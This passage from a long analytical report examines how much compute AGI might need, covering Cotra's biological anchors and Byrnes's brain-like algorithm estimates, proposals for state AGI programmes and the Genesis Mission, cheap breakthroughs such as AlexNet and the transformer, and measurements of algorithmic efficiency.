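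Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than evolution. Animal populations grow as large as their habitats allow, which is much larger than an efficient search would need, and luck plays a big part in which animals survive. Some existing systems had already done better. AlphaStar could do a good deal more than an early jellyfish, though its whole training run used only as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution. She still kept the estimate at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for things she had left out, and gave a 90% chance that this much compute would be enough.

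*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, instead starts with the energy that the Earth has received from the sun and converts it into FLOP at the rate at which a human body turns energy into calculation. This gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰, while the brain's conversion rate gives 6 × 10⁴⁰. The report is a draft from a two-month, part-time project. Even if the lower figure is right, it is only five times smaller than 10⁴¹, which makes little difference when the cost is billions of years of economic output.

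A more serious objection, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Nuño Sempere, is that the estimate leaves out the environment. A simulated animal needs something to see, eat and run away from. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out how much compute this would take but made little progress, because nobody knows how detailed the world would have to be. If a simulation used as much compute on the environment as on the nervous systems, it would have about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly what a graphics card could do in the early 2010s, but only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm. A coarse world might therefore add little to the total, while one that was realistic for every worm could make it many orders of magnitude larger.

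No government could pay for a search on this scale. The fully automated searches Christiano had in mind, which would use 10²⁸ to 10³³ operations, would have to be at least 100 million times as efficient as evolution. They would also have to avoid the long wait for results that slows an evolution-like search.

### Whether brain estimates need a penalty

*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* is Byrnes's reply to Cotra's treatment of the lifetime anchor. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people can understand but nobody has discovered yet. Cotra had explicitly set this possibility aside. If it is true, her comparisons with GPT-3 and AlphaStar are much weaker evidence, because an algorithm that learns the way a brain does should need about as much data as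 a brain.

Byrnes also argued that the penalty of 1,000 counts human inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted what neurons do into operations on a computer chip, and the price of those operations reflects how wasteful chips are. In Byrnes's example, running 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the hardware of the time would take about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, and it would make no sense to raise that figure to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human inventions are generally 1,000 times worse than natural ones.

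He expected the right multiplier to be well below one, because the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is for imitating the neurons, and an algorithm that did the same job directly should need less. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, about 30 neurons might be wired in a loop to produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer who understood their purpose could replace them with one line of code for a sine wave.

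The double-counting argument is a valid objection to Cotra's comparison with manufactured goods, but it doesn't account for the trial and error needed to reproduce what babies are born with. Cotra and Byrnes were also considering different stages of development. Cotra asked what researchers could do within a few years using existing methods, while Byrnes's multiplier applies after people have spent several years using the new algorithm and making it efficient. The first working version could need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, and a later version could need less than a brain.

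In *Open Thread 422* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander passed on another weakness, found by the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times worse than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could not show how good machine learning was in 2020.

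### Byrnes's estimate of one graphics card

Byrnes's 2025 claim that one gaming card could train AGI grew out of his 2023 post, which was mainly about running an AGI. In that post he gave a 75% chance that a PC with one NVIDIA RTX 4090, then a top gaming card, could run at human speed an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate was for about three years after researchers had learned how to build such an AGI.

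He began with Carlsmith's figures and chose the low end of most of them, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He then divided by perhaps another 100 to account for programming the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons, though he said he was not justifying that number. He illustrated the difference with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. A program that imitated the console perfectly needed a PC with about 1,000 times its clock speed, but less exact programs could run the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s. He concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second was a very conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ the card can do.

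When Byrnes wrote the post, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after its invention, about 3,000 times his limit. Byrnes suspected that those forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms. He also listed reasons he might be wrong, and thought the most likely was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use more compute to compensate.

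#### Memory

A fast chip is not much use if it can't fetch data quickly enough. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes guessed that an adult stores no more than 10 gigabytes of useful information. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge that a language model has, and that this could be compressed to about one gigabyte. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

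A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He kept his overall conclusion. He had already argued that people use only a small part of what they know in any one thought.

Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the brain and AI hardware, thought that training an AGI would take about 1,000 cards because of memory. As Byrnes summarises his view, information stored compactly takes more calculation to use, so a compressed brain would need far more calculation. If Cannell is right, the estimate should be based on synapses, and reading one byte for each synapse once a second would take 100 times the card's reading speed.

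Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to use more memory to reduce the calculation it needs. By his rough comparison, GPT-3 produces ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the corresponding part of the cortex. But this assumes that one step of GPT-3 is worth about as much as a human thought, which is much of what people disagree about.

#### From running to training

Raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky, whom Byrnes cites, estimates that the corresponding ratio for language models could be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms differ. If a brain-like algorithm has a brain-like ratio, people who can afford to run an AGI can also afford to train one.

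In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes puts the training compute at a thousandth of what GPT-4 used, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, one RTX 4090 would take more than seven years. Byrnes guesses "many months", so he must be assuming that the card works faster or the algorithm needs less compute. He expects researchers would actually use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Many groups could still afford that, so the number of chips matters less than whether the algorithm exists.

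#### Whether one discovery could make AGI cheap

Some sceptics doubt that a single insight can greatly reduce the compute needed for thinking in general. They argue that a system needs a lot of information about whiskers, ears and fur to recognise a cat, and that no insight removes the need to learn it. This is a good argument against a simple program with all its knowledge built in, but a weaker one against a simple program that learns, since a short learning algorithm can pick up a great deal of complicated knowledge.

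A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a stronger case, because it allows for a new kind of algorithm. The commenter expects early versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and expects developers to run them on the biggest clusters and combine them with language models. AI that could automate much of AI research would then exist on a large cluster more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter points out that the ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but turning them into today's systems took years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best.

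A thousand human lifetimes is 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as Cotra's estimate before she adjusted it. If the commenter is right, the first AGI would come from a very large training run even though a design needing little compute was possible. Byrnes had considered this in 2023 and answered that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or university group that found the algorithm might keep developing it on the machines it had. It could do that if early versions needed about as much compute as a brain, but not if they needed 1,000 times as much.

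### The objection that somebody would have found it

Cotra's adjustment for what companies had already tried is a version of the common objection that somebody would have found a cheap route to AGI by now. The objection is a good argument against the idea that the methods of 2020 could have produced AGI for a few million dollars, because companies had both the methods and the money. It is much weaker against an algorithm that nobody has thought of, because, as Byrnes put it, "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." Critics who want to rule out such an algorithm have to argue that researchers would have thought of it.

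In 2025 Byrnes answered that argument with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had proved it, despite a long-standing $1 million prize, but he argued that a proof could still exist and need not be extremely complicated. He also thought companies might not have been able to find one even by spending billions of dollars.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on computer-checkable proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). As Byrnes had said might be the case, a proof was possible all along, and the long failure to find one was poor evidence that none existed.

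But Byrnes chose the problem as an example of one that could stay unsolved despite great effort, and AI helped solve it less than a year and a half later. If AI can find things that people have missed for so long, and the labs are looking for a brain-like algorithm, then another few years without one would be stronger evidence that none exists than the past few decades have been. A frontier lab could also find the algorithm first, using very expensive models, even if the algorithm could run on a gaming card.

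The proof is also a reason to doubt a prediction in the same essay. Byrnes expected language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only in the way that tools such as Google or the programming library PyTorch do. An AI that can help prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859 does more than a search engine.

There are still reasons to doubt that language models will find a new learning algorithm. In mathematics, people can state exactly what they want to prove, and a computer can check each step. Nobody can yet specify what a brain-like algorithm has to do that precisely, and the only sure way to test a candidate is to train it. But this is a smaller obstacle if Byrnes is right that the algorithm needs little compute. If a full test takes ten chips and two weeks, a lab could let its AI systems try thousands of ideas, which makes it harder to explain why they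 would not find the algorithm.

Byrnes said he wasn't sure he would care if language models discovered the new paradigm, because he was worried about what would happen afterwards. But whether they do affects who gets the algorithm first, because a company whose own AI found it could keep it secret, at least for a while.

### Cotra's forecast in hindsight

Cotra's forecast put AGI in the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040. By 2026, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. He relied on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who had published an updated model in 2023.

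Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the expected rate would produce a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one. They were fairly close on spending and on the price of compute. Their biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed was about 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at about 200%.

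Cotra took her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure their progress toward a model that nobody has built. But even the study's rate is an efficiency gain of only about 70% a year. In Alexander's view, the rate was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods for the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

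Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, objected that she used single numbers for inputs such as algorithmic progress, so the final forecast did not reflect her uncertainty about them. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

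The anchors mattered less. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander adds that removing every anchor except a brain-sized model with feedback every few hours or days would hardly have changed Cotra's result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He concludes that her basic approach was sound but that one badly wrong number spoiled the result.

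*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the approach itself was bad. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel and five such steps give a total error of less than a factor of five. They don't work if the estimator doesn't understand one of the steps, and the critic thinks Alexander's defence wrongly assumes that errors of this kind also cancel. The critic also thinks that an anchor whose compute estimate came mostly from nematodes should have cast doubt on the other anchors.

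The critic also thinks Alexander missed a change in how AI improves. GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models use more compute on each answer, which Cotra's model did not cover. One commenter replied that this can soon cost more than hiring a person, so it makes little difference in the long term.

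Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same result would have taken about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor. One more year of growth at the measured rate would give about 10²⁹. So if Huang and Brockman were right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, the compute it took was probably closer to the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a 5% weight, than to any of the hypotheses she preferred. This AGI would not have been transformative in her sense, since the world economy is not growing by 30% a year.

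The savings came from improving language models, and Alexander notes that the paradigm shift some of Cotra's critics expected has not happened, so the savings don't show that Byrnes was right about brain-like algorithms. The largest training runs also remained expensive. Although 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is far less than Cotra expected AGI to need, it would have cost $500 million at the 2019 price, more than a university or a small company could come close to paying.

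## State programmes and small teams in the history of AI

A government can spend far more than a university or a small company, but what the money buys depends on the price of compute. A rough estimate from 2025 put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-3, at $200,000, which is a fifteenth of the 2019 price.

### What a state could buy

The 2025 estimate came with a forecast that the price would fall to about $30,000 within five years, but so far it seems to have risen. Renting an H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre chip, cost $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that speed. On those assumptions, 3 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $580,000, or half as much if developers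 use less precise 8-bit numbers. Part of the difference from the 2025 figure may come from different assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

Newer chips don't obviously lower the cost of compute. EconoTimes put the rental price of NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about three and a half times the H100's price for a chip a little over twice as fast, although the two prices come from different measures.

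The table shows what the compute in the earlier examples would cost at each price. The 2026 price is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the table rounds world output to $100 trillion a year.

| | 2019 price | 2025 estimate | October 2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP (low end of Christiano's range for an automated search) | $100 billion | $7 billion | $19 billion |
| 10²⁹ FLOP (the search that found Design A) | $1 trillion | $67 billion | $190 billion |
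| 10³³ FLOP (high end of Christiano's range) | 100 years of world output | 7 years | 19 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (evolution anchor) | 10 billion years of world output | 700 million years | 2 billion years |
| What $300 billion buys | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

At the 2026 price, a $300 billion programme could pay for the cheapest search in Christiano's range 16 times over, but the most expensive would cost more than 6,000 times the programme's budget. The price matters much less here than the uncertainty about how much compute the search needs, because the three prices differ by a factor of at most 15, while the ends of Christiano's range differ by a factor of 100,000.

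The same $300 billion would pay for about eight million training runs of the size Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need, far more than anyone has ideas to test.

No government could rent $300 billion worth of chips at the October price, because demand on that scale would push the price up. It would have to buy chips or take them over. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, imagine a US programme that combines private companies' AI chips and spends the same share of national output as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo moon programme. That share was 0.8%, which would be about $244 billion a year today.

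Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho also made an estimate from NVIDIA's projected sales to US companies, assuming that the project got most of the chips, and arrived at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They concluded that the country could manage a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and two years ahead of the existing trend. A state searching for new AI designs could use the chips all year instead of for 100 days and get three or four times as much compute.

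Berg and Ho checked whether there would be enough electricity. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could get it by claiming the output of gas plants that companies already planned to build. Time could be a tighter constraint, because a developer that wants to train a model thousands of times larger than its last one first has to run a series of medium-sized experiments, and a bigger budget does little to shorten that series. Berg and Ho left out the effect of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips just when a government most wanted them.

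### The Manhattan Project as a model

Advocates of a national AGI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That project took about three and a half years, cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and used 0.4% of US output at its peak. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked under what conditions a similar project could produce AGI.

Levin and Maas argue that whether a very large budget can speed up work on a problem depends on its "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its output on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had about half a century of atomic research behind them and could list the remaining problems,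 such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway", when the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened and a very large budget can shorten the rest of the work from decades to a few years.

The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on the sites in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. It tried several ways of enriching uranium at once because nobody knew which would work best, but there were only a handful of candidates. In AI terms, the project was mostly like a final training run rather than a search for an algorithm. It is a reasonable precedent for a state that believes language models will become AGI if they get large enough, but a poor one for a state looking for an unknown algorithm.

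Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds other problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. One person can do enormous harm in both cases, but an American president would do it by ordering a launch, while the head of an AI company would do it by releasing a model that other people then misuse. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of that public release. The government also had no rival bomb companies to deal with in 1942, whereas an AGI project would have to start from work that private firms already own.

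In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that AGI research was probably still some way from its runway, but that it might already be on it, in which case scaling up models like GPT-3 would be enough. They also described a world with no runway, which is very close to what Byrnes expects. One theoretical breakthrough that costs almost nothing to implement suddenly makes AGI possible on existing machines, so a government never gets a list of problems to spend money on.

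They considered it unlikely, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave detector all required large-scale engineering. But they had chosen these precedents from among the world's biggest scientific projects, so all of them were naturally big. A list that included general relativity and the structure of DNA would have supported the opposite conclusion.

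They also estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively more than the private sector could afford. No AI lab had raised even a few billion dollars a year, they noted, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research. They reasoned that some of that money would have gone into AGI if it were within reach. Five years later, Berg and Ho projected that US buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without any national project.

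By Levin and Maas's test, investors now behave as if AI had reached the runway, though many are paying for products they can sell today. It has also become harder to name anything that only a government could afford. A state's main advantage would be its power to pool everyone's chips in one project. Berg and Ho thought this alone would move AI forward by about a year.

### Two programmes from the 1980s

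Japan and the United States both launched national programmes for machine intelligence in the 1980s. The Japanese trade ministry's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and spent about $400 million over ten years. Its planners wanted computers that would reason by applying rules of logic on many processors at once, and eventually hold conversations, translate languages and give expert advice. The project's engineers built parallel machines and a programming language for them, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy special ones. The machines also never came close to the reasoning the planners had promised. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

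Partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. It planned to demonstrate its progress with a self-driving army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The programme produced useful work on computer vision, speech recognition and parallel computers, but nothing like general intelligence. Levin and Maas describe it as an attempt at what is now called AGI, made by an agency that wrongly thought the field was already advanced enough for a large project to succeed.

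These programmes, often cited as evidence that states can't buy machine intelligence, had much less compute than the word "supercomputer" suggests. Around 1984 a Cray X-MP, one of the fastest machines in the world, cost about $15 million and could do roughly 8 × 10⁸ FLOP per second. If DARPA had spent its whole $1 billion on these machines and run them continuously for ten years, it would have got less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, could do that in under three days. On Cotra's figures, a human brain does about 60,000 times as much computation between birth and adulthood as the Crays would have done in those ten years.

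Both programmes also relied mainly on one family of methods, in which people write down knowledge as explicit rules and the machine reasons with them. In the search-rate model, they count as a few costly tests rather than hundreds. Their failure is therefore good evidence against spending heavily on one approach before anybody knows whether it works. It is much weaker evidence about what a state could do with 10²⁹ FLOP and a long list of candidates.

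### Proposals for a US project since 2024

The idea of a state project came back with the success of language models. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that officials in Washington would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposal gave few details. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also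 relied on contracts with industry.

A longer treatment, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), covers who should own such a project, how to fund it and how to protect it from spies. It argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. If so, a state could pay for an enormous search, like the one that found Design A, and its main rival could steal the result.

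The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national project in late 2026. President Trump created it in November 2025 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the order does not mention AGI. The order requires the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and use it on problems in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. A White House web page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now presents the mission as its main programme of "SI-for-Science", where SI stands for super intelligence, but the mission is still not a programme to build a super intelligence.

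The Genesis Mission's budget is also much smaller than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and that companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. The agencies' commitment is about 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today if it took the same share of US output. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and in November 2026 a Senate committee proposed capping the department's spending on the mission at about $468 million. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said that it was "limited by funding".

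The mission also funds many separate projects rather than one very large search. Officials chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). If the whole $5 billion went to those projects, each would get about $18 million on average. The US government has so far paid for many medium-sized experiments in using AI and left the largest training runs to companies.

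Trump has also considered having the government own part of those companies. In June 2026 he told reporters that he was open to a partnership between the government and AI firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Owning shares in a lab would give the government part of its profits, but that alone would not add to the lab's compute or combine it with anyone else's. By early December 2026 Congress had not created the AGI project that its commission had recommended two years earlier.

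### Breakthroughs on small budgets

The big state programmes disappointed, while some of the most important advances in AI came from very cheap experiments. Two of these, AlexNet and the transformer, led to most of the field's later progress.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and entered it in a 2012 contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. AlexNet's guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. They had trained the network for five or six days on two gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each. Within a few years almost everyone working on computer vision had switched to neural networks.

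AlexNet's main ingredients, including layers that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, were already known, and some dated from the 1980s. The Toronto group found that these old methods worked far better in a bigger network with more data. This result is awkward for both sides of the debate, because a tiny team showed the value of more compute for the price of a used car. The team also depended on an expensive dataset that other people had paid for. The contest's 1.2 million training pictures came from ImageNet, a collection that tens of thousands of online workers had helped to label.

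The transformer was more of an invention. Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer compares all the words at once, which suits graphics chips. The researchers trained their larger model for three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips, and it translated English into German better than any earlier system. At the cloud prices of the time, that run would have cost about $1,000 to $1,500.

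The final run was only part of the cost, because the team had compared many versions of the design before settling on one. They also worked for one of the richest companies in the world, among people who understood large neural networks. An outsider could have afforded the experiment but might not have known which one to run. A small test was enough to show that the transformer was good at translation, and much larger tests later showed how much more it could do.

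| | AlexNet (2012) | Transformer (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the paper | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hardware for the final training run | 2 gaming cards | 8 data-centre chips | A large Microsoft cluster |
| Length of the run | 5 to 6 days | 3.5 days | Not published |
| Compute | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Cost at the October 2026 price | About $1 | About $45 | About $600,000 |

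In the earlier search-rate example, a cheap test cost $10,000 and a costly one $100 million. At the October 2026 price, $10,000 buys more than 200 runs the size of the original transformer's, so both AlexNet and the transformer would easily count as cheap tests. $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. GPT-3 lies between the two.

### GPT-3 and discovery by scale

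GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2, the model OpenAI had released a year earlier, but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The main discovery was how much the extra size improved the model's ability to learn new tasks from a few examples.

A small experiment would have missed much of this, as the arithmetic results show. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The largest version could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but the second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time and solved fewer than a tenth of the harder problems. A group that could train only the 13-billion-parameter version, which took less than a tenth as much compute as the largest, might reasonably have concluded that language models were bad at arithmetic.

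The smaller models' predictions became smoothly more accurate with size, which gave OpenAI a reason to pay for the largest model, GPT-3. But no one could tell from this trend which abilities would appear or when. In terms of the search-rate model, GPT-3 is an example of the chance of success rising steeply with the size of the test.

GPT-3 is a weaker example of an experiment that only a state could pay for. Levin and Maas cite an estimate that its compute cost $12 million, which they note is less than the price of the missiles on one fully loaded F-35 fighter and the pilot's helmet. Any of the world's larger governments and hundreds of companies could have paid for it in 2020, but hardly any had a reason to think it was worth trying. OpenAI did, which suggests that knowing what to scale up was scarcer at the time than the money to do it.

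### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

A thought experiment from online debates about AI is meant to separate the effects of computing power and ideas. Suppose you could send researchers in 2008 either a warehouse of today's chips, with no explanation of how they are used now, or the main research papers published since then, without the chips. Which would bring modern AI sooner?

People who choose the chips point to AlexNet, whose methods already existed. They argue that the researchers of 2008 would mostly have had to try those methods on a larger scale, and with thousands of times more compute might soon have stumbled on the rest. People who choose the papers reply that running old methods on modern chips isn't enough to get modern results, because researchers still have to decide what to try, write the code and interpret the results. For most of the past 15 years, these jobs took more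 of researchers' time than waiting for the computer did. One participant guessed that researchers with today's chips would still have taken many years to get to GPT-3.

The hardware of 2008 was better than people tend to remember. That summer NVIDIA began selling the GTX 280, a gaming card with a top speed of about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, for about $650. If a program could use a fifth of that speed, then:

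- One card could have trained AlexNet in about a month.
- Fifty cards could have trained the original transformer in about a month.
- About 2,500 cards could have trained GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 with six billion parameters, in a year.
- More than 50,000 cards could have trained GPT-3 in a year.

The cards for GPT-J would have cost less than $2 million, and those for GPT-3 about $35 million. The true costs would have been several times higher, since the cards had little memory and moving data between thousands of them would have been slow and difficult. Even so, chips were not the main thing missing for these systems. A university department that had the papers could have trained AlexNet in 2008 if it also had the pictures, which ImageNet's creators were still collecting. A large company could have trained a useful language model.

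Although this seems to favour the view that ideas are scarce and compute is not, sending back the papers saves both the thinking and the experiments, so the thought experiment can't show which took longer. A paper from 2017 contains an idea and evidence that it works, and researchers needed a lot of compute to get that evidence. If the 2008 researchers instead received a list of 10,000 untested ideas that included the transformer, testing them all at the size of the original transformer would take about 40,000 card-years, nearly as much compute as training GPT-3. Testing smaller versions first would be faster, if small tests were reliable.

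### The missing record of failures

These cases are a biased sample. People remember AlexNet and the transformer because they worked. A failed national programme leaves behind budgets, official reviews and newspaper articles, but two graduate students whose idea fails on a pair of gaming cards usually don't write it up. A comparison of famous cases will therefore show small projects that succeeded next to large ones that failed, even if large projects are the better investment.

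The size of this effect depends on how many small projects there were. Suppose that between 2000 and 2017 researchers tried 100,000 small AI projects at $100,000 each, and that AlexNet and the transformer were the only two breakthroughs. That is one breakthrough per $5 billion. The Fifth Generation project and the Strategic Computing Initiative together spent about $1.4 billion, so even if their money had been just as productive, they would have had about a 75% chance of producing no breakthroughs. On these assumptions, the failure of both programmes is very weak evidence that state programmes are less productive than small projects.

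If there were only 1,000 small projects, small teams produced one breakthrough for every $50 million spent. At that rate the two state programmes should have produced about 28 between them, so their failure would look far worse. Nobody counted the small projects, so nobody knows which figure is closer. The state programmes also came decades earlier, when compute cost far more, so a fair comparison would need to include small projects from the 1980s.

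AlexNet showed that a discovery can change the field without a large budget, and GPT-3 showed that a small test can fail to reveal what a method can do. But a few famous examples can't establish how often either happens.

The record of state efforts may also be incomplete, since a government could run an AGI project in secret. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought this unlikely, because AI researchers work so openly that such a large project would at least have started persistent rumours.

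## Statistical estimates of how fast algorithms have cut the compute needed

Researchers have tried to measure how fast AI methods improve across many systems, because a few famous breakthroughs are a poor guide to the usual rate. This rate affects how soon a university could afford a result that only a frontier lab can afford today. Most studies find that the compute needed for a given result falls quickly, but estimates of the yearly reduction for language models range from less than twofold to about 60-fold.

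### How the measurement works

Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and find the least compute that anyone in each year used to train a system that reached it. If this amount keeps falling by the same proportion, then

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/T)

where C(t) is the compute needed after t months and T is the halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. Each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/T). With a halving time of 8 months, for example, 12/8 is 1.5 and 2^1.5 is about 2.8, so the same result takes 2.8 times less compute each year. Over ten years that becomes a saving of about 33,000-fold, while a halving time of 16 months would give only about 180-fold.

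Researchers commonly estimate T in two ways. They can plot the systems that used the least compute to reach a single level of performance and draw a line through them, but often only a handful of such systems exist. Or they can collect many systems at different levels and fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and date. This uses far more data, but the estimate will be wrong if the equation is wrong.

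### Algorithms outside machine learning

In 2013, Katja Grace made an early comparison of the gains from better algorithms and better hardware across six fields: game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research, machine learning and SAT solving, which means finding values that make a logical formula true. In many of these fields, algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that her estimates took a lot of judgement. For chess and Go, she used published results to estimate how much a program's rating rises when hardware speed doubles, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. Grace called the figures optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

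Later researchers compared the effects of better algorithms and better hardware more directly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress over those 20 years. In chess, Adamczewski compared programs running at the same clock speed and concluded that hardware had mattered about twice as much as software.

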